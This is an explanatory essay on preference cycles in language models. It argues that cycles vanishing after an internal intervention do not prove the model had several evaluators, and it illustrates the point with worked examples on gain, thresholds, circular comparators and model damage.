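# Why restored transitivity after an internal intervention does not prove a model had multiple evaluators

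## What is a preference cycle, and why would removing one seem to reveal competing evaluators?

A preference cycle is a set of choices that no ranking can reproduce. The smallest has three options, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Language models produce such cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked GPT-OSS 20B which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

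These choices violate transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Decision theorists generally treat transitivity as a basic requirement of rational choice, and the classic argument for it is the "money pump". Someone with the cycle above would pay a little to swap B for A, a little more to swap A for C, and a little more to swap C for B. Each trade looks like an improvement, but the person ends up with B again and less money.

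Researchers with access to a language model's internals can remove or alter part of the model and ask the same questions again. If the preference cycles then disappear, one possible explanation is that several internal evaluators had favored different choices and the intervention disabled one of them. That may be true in a particular case, but the disappearance of the cycles does not establish it.

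### Why one set of scores cannot produce a cycle

Suppose a model gives every option a fixed score and always picks the higher one. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C, so the model can't complete a cycle by choosing C over A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a single score per response can represent a pattern of majority preferences if and only if the pattern contains no cycle. A genuine cycle therefore rules out one fixed scale as the whole explanation of the choices, but it doesn't establish what the explanation is.

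Models usually choose with some probability, so a graded measure helps. The log-odds margin of A over B is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of picking A. It is zero at 50%, about 1.1 at 75%, and negative when the model favours B. Under logistic choice, the standard assumption in this field, the margin is simply the difference between the two scores. Going round a triad (any three options together with the three choices among them) and adding up the margins then gives

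(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

This total is the cyclic sum. Any single fixed scale makes it zero, however noisy the individual choices are.

The cyclic sum can be nonzero even when there is no cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to judge answers written by various models. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. A fixed scale would predict that GPT-4-Turbo's answers win 68% of the time against Opus's. They won 72%, so the cyclic sum is about −0.19, a small misfit that reverses no preference.

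### How to count cycles

Ten options give 45 pairs and 120 triads. If a model has chosen within every pair, counting cyclic triads is enough to detect any cycle, because every longer cycle contains a cyclic triad.

Nobody has to inspect the 120 triads one by one. M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith gave a shortcut in *On the method of paired comparisons* (1940), which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to language models. Let n be the number of options and sᵢ the number of comparisons that option i wins. The number of cyclic triads is

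d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triads. The second counts the transitive ones, because each transitive triad has exactly one option that beats both others, and an option with sᵢ wins does so in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triads. When ten options are in perfect order, their wins run from 9 down to 0, both terms equal 120, and d is zero.

Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, as Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) set out in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*. In two of the eight, each option wins once, which produces a cycle in one direction or the other. Random guessing would therefore make a quarter of triads cyclic on average, or 30 of the 120 triads among ten options, with a standard deviation of a little under 5. Ten options allow at most 40 cyclic triads, so guessing comes fairly close to the maximum.

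Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count of cyclic triads into a significance test. With nine options, guessing yields 21 cyclic triads on average. The table in Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* shows that guessing has a less than 5% chance of yielding 13 or fewer. A judge with 13 or fewer is probably following some order, even if imperfectly.

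When answers are probabilistic, a cycle in a single round may be an accident of sampling. A cycle in the majorities, where the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time each, is much harder to dismiss. Maas and colleagues repeated every comparison an odd number of times and regarded a cycle as more likely to be genuine if the choices in it never changed across repetitions. With language models, researchers can often skip the repetitions and read the choice probabilities directly.

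### How often language models produce cycles

Xu and colleagues had judge models compare three answers to the same instruction in pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced non-transitive preferences, and the rate was highest when the three models that wrote the answers were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how well matched those models were, which is not far below the rate that coin flips would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed position bias on more than 96% of the instructions, meaning that it tended to choose an option for its place or label in the prompt rather than its content.

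Position bias did not explain all of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, since some remained among instructions on which swapping the order never changed its verdict. The rate of non-transitive preferences also varied with the wording of the request. A structured checklist lowered it slightly, while allowing the judge to declare ties raised it. Asking the judge to reason step by step also raised it, even though this reduced position bias.

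Newer models still produce cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models compare four candidate answers to each prompt. The share of these sets with at least one cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which violation was worse in pairs drawn from sets of seven moral violations. The answers fitted a single ranking in only 36 of the 60 sets.

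These percentages are hard to compare because a bigger set has more chances for a cycle to appear. The last column below gives the share of cases that would contain a cycle if every choice were a coin flip with no ties.

| Measurement | One case is | Cases with a cycle | Under coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | a triad | 4–8% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | a triad | 21–23% | 25% |
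| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | a set of four | 5–8% | 62.5% |
| Wasson and colleagues | a set of seven | 40% | 99.8% |

The 40% looks like the worst result in the table, and relative to guessing it is far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21%.

The moral-choice experiment also shows that transitivity can appear without any change to the model, so its return is not necessarily a discovery. In 8 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed whether a set fitted a single ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, the averaging produced a clean ranking for four of the five models.

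### Evaluators, and how researchers intervene on them

A language model converts its prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until they determine the next word. Researchers look for directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which the model seems to represent some property, such as whether a sentence is in French or how risky an action is.

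The two main interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. Steering shifts the activations along a chosen direction by adding a vector to them while the model runs.

Here, an evaluator is an internal process that by itself assigns each option a value, and so ranks the options, and that can change while other such processes stay the same. A component that nudges every answer toward whichever option comes first is not an evaluator, because it affects choices without valuing the options. Two rankings that a statistician can extract from a model's answers do not count as two evaluators if no intervention can change one without changing the other.

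In AI alignment research, the idea that a model might contain several evaluators comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed. According to this theory, a trained agent is a set of competing drives, each active in only some contexts. If that is right, competition between drives could cause preference cycles, and silencing one drive to see whether the cycles vanish looks like a direct test.

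### An example in which the inference works

Suppose a model has exactly two evaluators, and one is picked at random to make each choice. Evaluator 1 scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, and is picked 60% of the time. Evaluator 2 scores them as 20, 10 and 0, and is picked the other 40%. Each evaluator chooses by the logistic rule.

| | Evaluator 1 alone | Evaluator 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
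| A over B | 27% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| B over C | 27% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| C over A | 88% | under 0.1% | 53% |
| Order | C, B, A | A, B, C | none |
| Cyclic sum | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

Each evaluator ranks the options consistently, but the model's majority choices form a cycle because evaluator 2 always follows its ranking and evaluator 1 only usually does. Evaluator 1 makes 60% of the decisions. It ranks B above A by only one point, so it still picks A 27% of the time, which contributes 16 percentage points. Evaluator 2 always picks A and contributes its full 40, so A wins with 56%. B beats C by the same margin for the same reason. Evaluator 1 ranks C above A by two points, so it picks C 88% of the time, which is just enough for C to beat A with 53%.

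If we ablate evaluator 2, the model ranks C, B, A, and if we ablate evaluator 1 instead, it ranks A, B, C. The cycle disappears in both cases, and someone who knew how this model worked could correctly attribute that to the removal of an evaluator.

The example would have no cycle if both evaluators were completely firm, because the preferences of the one making 60% of the decisions would win every comparison. It would also have no cycle if the model averaged the evaluators' scores before choosing. A 60/40 average gives A 8 points, B 4.6 and C 1.2, which ranks the options on a single fixed scale. So a model can have two evaluators that disagree about everything and never produce a cycle in its majority choices.

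The cycle would also be nearly impossible to detect from a single answer per pair. In single rounds, the two-evaluator model gives a cyclic triad about 26% of the time, almost exactly the 25% expected if each answer were a coin flip. Removing evaluator 2 would halve the rate to about 13%, but evaluator 1 alone would still produce cycles, purely through noise.

### The form of the argument

Spelled out, the reasoning from an experiment of this kind goes as follows.

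1. The intact model's choices contain cycles.
2. A single evaluator with fixed scores cannot produce cycles, apart from noise.
3. So the model has more than one evaluator.
4. After researchers ablate or steer some component, the cycles are gone.
5. If the model had several evaluators and the intervention silenced all but one, the cycles would go.
6. So the intervention silenced an evaluator, and the survivor produced the remaining order.

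Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a judge can lack a single fixed scale without containing several evaluators. Iida repeats the explanations that Kendall and Babington Smith gave in 1940 for a judge's cycles. Some items may differ by less than the judge can detect, the quality being judged may not vary along a single line, or several such effects may occur at once. Recent explanations of cycles in language models also differ. *Voting with the Graph* attributes them mainly to random error, while Xu and colleagues attribute them to position bias together with shifting criteria of comparison. Chawla and colleagues attribute them to a mixture of orderings, but explicitly do not offer this as an account of the model's mechanism.

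The larger fault is the inference from steps 4 and 5 to step 6, which affirms the consequent ("if P then Q; Q; therefore P"). Removing one of two evaluators would restore transitivity, but so would many other changes, because transitivity is easy to produce. Pokharel and colleagues describe a procedure that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison in line with the shuffle. Its reports never form a cycle, even though it evaluates nothing. Wasson and colleagues make the same point about moral judgment, where choices that fit an order may still come from a process with no moral content.

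An intervention can restore transitivity in several ways. It might change how strongly the evaluators respond while leaving all of them in place. It might damage the model so broadly that it can make only crude distinctions, or cause it to fall back on one simple rule, such as picking the longer option. The model's answers might stop depending on the options, or the intervention might affect something other than its target.

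Restored transitivity is still some evidence for several evaluators, but its strength depends on how often the rival causes would also have produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silencing an evaluator restores transitivity 95% of the time and that the rivals together do so 80% of the time. Someone who began at even odds should then move from 50% to about 54%. If the rivals did so only 5% of the time, the same observation would justify 95%. The case for several evaluators therefore depends almost entirely on how often the rivals restore transitivity, which can't be learned from the disappearance of the cycles alone.

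No published experiment appears to have restored transitivity by an internal intervention and then drawn this conclusion, so the evidence comes from related experiments. One of the closest is in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). The experimenters offered a model two tasks, added a "preference vector" to the activations on the words of one task, and subtracted it from those of the other. This controlled which task the model chose, with similar strength even when one task was harmful and the other benign. A random vector of the same size had no effect. When both tasks were benign, subtracting the vector from one task alone could completely determine the choice, while adding it to one task alone had only a small effect. This is good evidence that a direction inside a model can control pairwise choice. Such a direction could be the output of one evaluator among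 several, or the common channel through which a single evaluation reaches the answer.

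## Can cycles come and go while the set of evaluators stays the same?

An intervention can remove every cycle without disabling an evaluator. It can do this by making the model choose the higher-scoring option more consistently, by moving a threshold in the model's decision rule, or by disrupting a process that compares options without scoring them.

### A change of gain

Suppose a model has a single evaluator, which scores A at 0.4, B at 0.2 and C at 0. Under logistic choice it picks A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 60%. The ranking is consistent but the preferences are weak. If a researcher samples one answer per pair, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.40, or about 12%. The opposite cycle is just as likely, so about 24% of triads are cyclic, close to the 25% that coin flips would give.

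Multiplying the three scores by ten reduces the rate of cycles to about 3%, although the model still has the same evaluator with the same ranking.

| Scores multiplied by | A over B | A over C | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 24% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% | 3% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Engineers call such a multiplier the gain. Users of a language model can change the gain from outside by setting the sampling temperature, since a temperature of 0.1 multiplies every log-odds margin by ten. Lowering the temperature does not disable an evaluator.

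Researchers can detect this case by reading the choice probabilities directly, because with one evaluator the majority choices never form a cycle at any gain. They can also compare how often cycles run in each direction. If the answers are independent, one direction is more common than the other by a factor of e raised to the cyclic sum. A single scale has a cyclic sum of zero, so the two directions are equally common. In the two-evaluator example described earlier, about 17% of triads cycle in one direction and 9% in the other.

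Changing the gain can also remove a majority cycle in a model with two evaluators. In that same example, doubling every score leaves the order C, B, A, and cutting every score by 30% leaves A, B, C. Ablating one evaluator or the other would leave the same two orders, but here both evaluators are still active. Multiplying the scores can break the cycle if it happens before the model picks an evaluator, but multiplying the final margins doesn't change any majority choice.

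Some interventions on real models seem to change the strength of preferences. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied word pairs that have a conventional but not compulsory order, such as "men and women". For 75 pairs in each of eight languages, they compared how often each order occurs in web text with the probability that language models assign to it.

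The researchers searched one model, Qwen3-4B, for a direction that tracks how lopsided the usage is, regardless of which order is more common. They trained linear probes to predict how far the frequency of the usual order is from 50%. In the best layer, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the true values, and the probes used only about 12 of the layer's 2,560 dimensions. The researchers then steered the model along that direction.

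Steering flattened the probabilities, making unlikely orders more likely and likely orders less likely. A direction that encoded a preference for particular orders would instead have pushed the probabilities of those orders up or down. Steering made "men and women" less probable in languages where the model had favoured that order, and more probable in Turkish, where the model had favoured the reverse. In Japanese and Chinese, the probability was already close to 100% and hardly changed.

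This experiment did not test transitivity, and a choice between two word orders cannot be cyclic. Yang and colleagues steered only one model. Steering mainly weakened its preferences, which would normally make sampled cycles more common. Still, steering along a direction can evidently change how strongly a model prefers things without imposing a ranking of its own.

### A change of threshold

A threshold can create a cycle even when a model's choices contain no noise. Suppose a model compares products in pairs by price and quality. It takes the cheaper one if the prices differ by more than 1, and otherwise takes the higher-quality one. The products are a basic one (price 1, quality 1), a standard one (2, 2) and a premium one (3, 3).

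Basic and standard differ in price by only 1, so the model takes the better one, standard. For the same reason it takes premium over standard. Basic and premium differ by 2, so it takes the cheaper one, basic, and completes the cycle.

| Price difference the model ignores | Basic or standard | Standard or premium | Basic or premium | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | basic | standard | basic | basic, standard, premium |
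| up to 1 | standard | premium | basic | none |
| up to 2 | standard | premium | premium | premium, standard, basic |

Changing the tolerance from 1 to 0 gives a pure price ranking of the three products, and changing it to 2 gives a pure quality ranking. The model still uses both criteria in each case, although one appears to have vanished. With a tolerance of 0, it picks the better of two products that cost the same. With a tolerance of 2, it picks basic over a luxury product (4, 4) because their prices differ by 3. Adding the luxury product also brings the cycles back, since the model picks luxury over premium, premium over basic, and basic over luxury. A researcher who tested only the original three products would miss this and might report that the price evaluator was gone.

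Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used a rule of this kind to predict cycles in human choices. His example was an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two applicants' IQ scores are within three points of each other, the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one.

Tversky designed five gambles to look for such behaviour. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 in the first gamble to 11/24 in the last, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first with the last.

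Tversky tried the gambles on 18 students, selected the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each of them make every comparison 20 times over five weeks. Six students' majority choices violated transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and five of these violations were statistically significant. One student took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but when comparing the first gamble with the last, chose the last 85% of the time. Random error around a single ranking would have produced violations equally often in both directions.

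Tversky also made these cycles rarer by changing only the gambles. He gave 36 new students three sets of gambles, and 13 of them showed the cyclic pattern on the original set. When he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, only 6 did. When he instead shrank the steps between prizes from 25 cents to 10, 8 did. If the students were using a threshold, changing the gambles changed how the differences between them compared with that threshold. An intervention inside a model could have the same effect by stretching or compressing the model's represented differences between options, without changing the threshold.

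In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by three scores. Tversky estimated each student's threshold from a first session and used it to design applicants that should produce cycles in that student's choices. Among the 15 students he selected, 30.7% of triads were cyclic. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the best-fitting threshold model 30.2%. None of the students realised that their choices were intransitive. When Tversky explained the rule to one of them, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

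The evidence from the gambles is disputed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to a statistical analysis that did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. The counterexample holds either way, because it needs only a possible rule, not one that people have been shown to use. Ranyard and Taylor's simplified version of Tversky's theory produces transitive or intransitive choices depending on its parameter values.

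The rule can produce cycles without a sharp threshold. Tversky considered a family of rules that take the difference between two options on each attribute, apply a function to each difference, and add up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, such a rule is always transitive only if every function is linear. With two attributes, transitivity requires the two functions to be the same apart from a change of units.

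For example, suppose a price advantage counts as the square of the price difference, and a quality advantage counts as 1.5 times the quality difference. Quality outweighs price by 1.5 to 1 between neighbouring products, but price outweighs quality by 4 to 3 between basic and premium, so the same cycle appears. If the price difference is not squared, quality outweighs price by 1.5 to 1 between neighbouring products and by 3 to 2 between basic and premium, so the order is premium, standard, basic. This changes only the shape of the price curve, and both attributes still influence every decision.

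### A comparator that never scores single options

In the examples so far, the model had something that ranked the options. A model with no evaluator at any stage can also produce a cycle and then lose it.

Suppose a model represents each option as a point on a circle of radius 1, with coordinates x and y. When it compares option 1 with option 2, the log-odds margin is the cross product of the two points:

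margin of 1 over 2 = x₁y₂ − y₁x₂.

The margin is positive when the shorter way round from option 1 to option 2 is anticlockwise. If A is at 10 degrees, B at 130 and C at 250, then going from A to B, B to C or C to A is a third of a turn anticlockwise. The margin for each of these pairs is 0.87, so the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time.

Neither coordinate ranks the options. A larger x helps an option against opponents with a positive y and hurts it against those with a negative y. The three values of y add up to zero, so on average a larger x gives no advantage, and the same holds for y.

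If a researcher deletes the y coordinate by setting it to zero, every margin becomes zero, so any small fixed bias decides the answers. Suppose the prompts always list the options in alphabetical order and the model slightly favours whichever comes first. Its majority choices are then A over B, B over C and A over C, which are transitive. The bias existed before the deletion but was too weak to overturn margins of 0.87.

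Ablation can also set a coordinate to a constant other than zero. Holding y at a constant c turns the margin into c(x₁ − x₂), the difference between two fixed scores. The ablated model now ranks the options, but the ablation created that ranking.

| | Intact | y set to 0 | y set to 0.5 | x set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 69% | 57% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 46% | 30% |
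| C over A | 70% | 50% | 34% | 64% |
| Order | none | none | A, C, B | C, A, B |

The last two ablations each produce a transitive ranking, and the two rankings differ. This does not show that the model has two evaluators, one per coordinate, because the intact model uses neither ranking, and setting y to −0.5 instead of 0.5 would reverse the ranking A, C, B to B, C, A.

This comparator is the simplest case of a design that AI researchers use to model human preferences that may contain cycles, which the usual approach of giving every answer a single score cannot represent. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn each answer into a vector and compared the vectors with a generalised cross product. They also point out that holding one coordinate at a nonzero constant restores the ordinary single-score model.

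The vector model predicted every comparison correctly in four artificial sets of cyclic preferences built to test the design, while single-score models got between 50% and 63% right. In one set, honest answers beat truthful ones, truthful answers beat helpful ones, and helpful answers beat honest ones. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. These results show that a language model can learn such a comparator, but not that ordinary language models contain one.

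Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, write the general form of the comparison as vᵀWv′, where v and v′ are the vectors of the two answers and W is a matrix that makes the result change sign when the answers swap places. They use a theorem from game theory which shows that any preference function of this sort splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part in exactly one way. The transitive part is a difference between two scores. In the cyclic part, every answer has the same average result across all possible opponents. Their own model computes the two parts separately and adds them.

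Suppose someone deletes the cyclic part of that model. All the cycles disappear and a clean ranking remains, as would happen if the deletion had removed a second evaluator. But the deleted part had no ranking to contribute, so the model has the same single evaluator before and after the deletion.

Huang and colleagues do something close to this when they use their model to train another. They give the cyclic part a weight of zero in the first round and raise the weight in later rounds. However, the cyclic part is free of any ranking only if the vectors average out to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). That part may therefore have picked up some of the ranking as well, as the researchers acknowledge.

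### Evidence that the cycles are more than noise

These examples show only what could happen, so a defender of the inference can reply that real cycles are different. If real cycles are more than noise around one ranking, several rankings are a natural explanation, and the loss of the cycles would suggest that one ranking now determines the choices. The best evidence for this reply comes from Chawla and colleagues, whose runaway-car example opened the discussion of cycles.

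The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. Besides the runaway-car choice, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels, and sampled answers repeatedly.

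Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. A model satisfies this condition at any gain if it gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise of the same kind to every score. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of the condition on average.

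Some shortfall will occur by chance, so they estimated how much to expect. They ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' win rates into a choice probability. They required only that the curve never fall as the gap grows. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

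Pooling answers across wordings or orders could itself create inconsistencies, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. They report results for 27 of the 28 model-task pairs, and the excess was significant in all eight conditions for each of those 27.

This rules out the simple gain example as an account of these choices, because one evaluator with a uniform gain would pass the test, but it does not rule out one evaluator whose gain depends on the pair. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, but the gain is lower when the model compares A with C because they are so unlike each other. The model might pick A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C only 62%. These choices fail the test, although there is one evaluator and no majority cycle. The threshold rule and the circular comparator also fail it. Chawla and colleagues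 list three explanations from earlier research: comparison on several attributes (for which they cite Tversky), correlated noise, and a mixture of rankings. They pursue the last of these.

In their mixture model, each answer starts with a random draw of one of up to five components, each with its own score for every item. The answer is then decided either by a coin flip or by applying the logistic rule to that component's scores. The researchers count components with a measure that equals 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well.

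| Effective number of components | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

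The researchers also hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices in them. The mixture usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single set of scores did. The gains were largest on the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities.

For comparison, fitting the same model to human answers about the runaway car gave 2.57 components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, represented a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, represented a preference for protecting doctors and executives. A mixture is the obvious explanation for the human answers because they came from many people, but it is one of several possible explanations for a language model's answers.

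The factual tasks show that the components need not be evaluators in any interesting sense. Four of the seven models have about two or more components on city populations, where only one answer is right. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest city, third in two of its components and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items, and distinguish it from the competing values they see in the moral task.

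The eight combinations with a count of 1.00 are a bigger problem for the mixture explanation. They include Gemma 3 12B on half-lives, jokes and cities, and all eight still fail the transitivity test in every condition. Their average excess shortfall is 0.033, not much below the 0.041 of the other nineteen. Gemma 4 31B has one component on the runaway car and about three on jokes, yet its excess shortfall is nearly three times as large on the runaway car. So something other than a mixture of rankings must cause at least some of the intransitivity.

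The counts are uncertain for other reasons too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a mixture from correlated noise, in which the errors on different comparisons are linked. In tests on simulated data, it was less accurate with five components, and the two highest counts in the table are close to five. The transitivity test controls for wording and order, but the mixture model pools all the answers, so some components may reflect differences between prompts. The researchers also compared the mixture only with single-score models, not with a threshold rule or a circular comparator.

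More fundamentally, the mixture model is fitted only to how often each item beats each other item. These win rates don't show which component produced which answer, so any mechanism that produces the same rates would fit equally well. The researchers make no claim about mechanism, but they suggest that studying the models' activations could provide independent support.

Win rates can sometimes rule out a mixture of rankings. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every choice comes from a randomly drawn ranking, the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. The circular comparator gives 70% for each, a total of 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce these rates. The threshold rule gives a total of 3. The limit may be hard to use in practice. For a cycle of five options, the limit is 4, and the choice rates of Tversky's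 student add up to 4.1. With 20 choices per pair, that excess is well within sampling error, so a mixture of rankings could also explain the student's choices.

### More evaluators can mean fewer cycles

Adding evaluators often reduces cycles and removing them often increases cycles, but the inference also assumes the opposite. An evaluator with scores 2, 1 and 0 produces cyclic triads about 13% of the time if it gives one answer per pair. If three such evaluators answer independently and the majority decides each pair, the rate falls to about 6%. Disabling two of the three would raise it back to about 13%.

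*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to get consistent judgments from inconsistent judges. In an earlier version of the work, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4o compared ten answers to each question in pairs, and its judgments contained at least one cycle on 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions.

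Their method adds up the preferences of several judge models for each pair of answers. It then looks for the ordering that contradicts as little of the combined preference as possible and discards the comparisons that go against it. The search is approximate because finding the best ordering exactly can take too long. Hu and colleagues prove that if each judge gets each comparison right more than half the time, and the judges err independently, the chance of failing to recover the true order shrinks exponentially as judges are added. Real language models probably share some errors, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

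The researchers used the method to choose the best of ten answers on five benchmarks. Three small judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 54.9 when the researchers only added up the judges' preferences, and 56.1 when the method also discarded the contradictory comparisons. A single judge with 72 billion parameters scored 53.1.

Adding judges doesn't always help, because combining judges that disagree systematically can create cycles that none of them has alone, as the two-evaluator example shows. The discarding step removes every cycle even with only one judge. It raised the 72-billion-parameter judge's score from 53.1 to 55.0 without changing the judge.

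## Can general damage to the model make cycles disappear?

Damage usually makes a model's choices noisier. Like a lower gain, this tends to raise the rate of cyclic triads towards the 25% expected from random choices.

Noise lowers the rate of cycles only in a model that cycles more often than random answers would. The threshold rule for choosing products produces the same cycle every time, so noise could cut its rate from 100% to the 25% expected from random answers, but no further.

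Comparisons between models are consistent with this. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the task they chose. Models that scored higher on a general capability index produced fewer cycles and had stronger preferences. A weak model differs from a damaged strong one, but weaker preferences are enough to produce more cycles in both.

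Anyone who blames damage for the loss of cycles therefore has to explain how damage could make the model's choices appear more consistent. This could plausibly happen in two ways. The damaged model may fail to answer some questions, so that many triads can't be counted. Or it may no longer be able to read one attribute of the options, which then stops conflicting with the others.

### Answers that drop out of the count

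Suppose researchers test 20 options, which make 190 pairs and 1,140 triads, and find 30 cycles in the intact model. After the intervention, the model gives usable answers to only 60% of the comparisons, and the rest are blank, garbled or off the list. A triad needs three usable answers, so if the failures are independent, 0.6³, or 21.6%, of triads should remain complete. That leaves about 246 triads, with 6.5 expected cycles. The expected count is nearly four-fifths lower than the original count, but the expected share of complete triads that are cycles is still 2.6%.

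| Usable answers | Complete triads | Expected cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,140 | 30 |
| 80% | 584 | 15.4 |
| 60% | 246 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 73 | 1.9 |

Dividing the number of cycles by the number of triads corrects for this, provided that the denominator excludes triads with a missing answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, sorts triads into transitive, cyclic and "not testable". Its example of an untestable triad is one in which B wins both of its comparisons and the third comparison has no result. Such a triad can't be cyclic whatever the missing answer is, but counting it as transitive would bias the cycle rate downward, because two answers are never enough to establish that a triad is cyclic. With 60% usable answers, including these triads would lower the measured rate from 2.6% to 1.1% without any change in the model's preferences.

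Failures may also follow a pattern. If the model fails on every question about five of the 20 options, 55% of the comparisons and 40% of the triads remain, whereas only 17% of the triads would remain if the same number of failures were scattered at random. Failures mainly on close comparisons are a bigger problem. Those comparisons are the most likely to produce cycles, so the rate of cycles per complete triad falls as well. Researchers can detect this by counting the cycles that the intact model produced in the triads that are still complete after the intervention. If it produced hardly any, the missing answers account for the fall.

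A strict rule for accepting cycles can have a similar effect even when the model answers every question. Suppose the intact model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. Researchers ask each question five times and accept a cycle only if the model gives the same answer to a question every time. They will accept this cycle 21% of the time. If damage weakens each preference to 70%, they will accept it only 0.5% of the time, although the majority choices still form the same cycle.

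Steered models sometimes give unusable answers. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model while it chose from a fixed list of personality descriptions. The paper's plots mark ranges of steering strength where the model's responses were invalid or not on the list.

### An attribute the model can no longer read

The threshold rule, under which quality decides unless the prices differ by more than 1, also illustrates the second route. Suppose damage leaves this rule intact but stops the model from telling prices apart. Every price difference now counts as zero, so the model always chooses the better product and ranks premium first, standard second and basic third.

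Adding the luxury product brought the cycles back when only the threshold had changed, but it doesn't bring them back in the damaged model. In this respect the damaged model behaves exactly like one that has lost a price evaluator. Unlike the damaged model, though, a model without a price evaluator could still report which product costs less. The damaged model also resembles one that has fallen back on a single simple rule, except that it would still use prices if it could read them.

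If the model loses information about quality instead of price, it must guess when two prices are within 1 of each other. It still picks basic over premium, and one round in four is cyclic.

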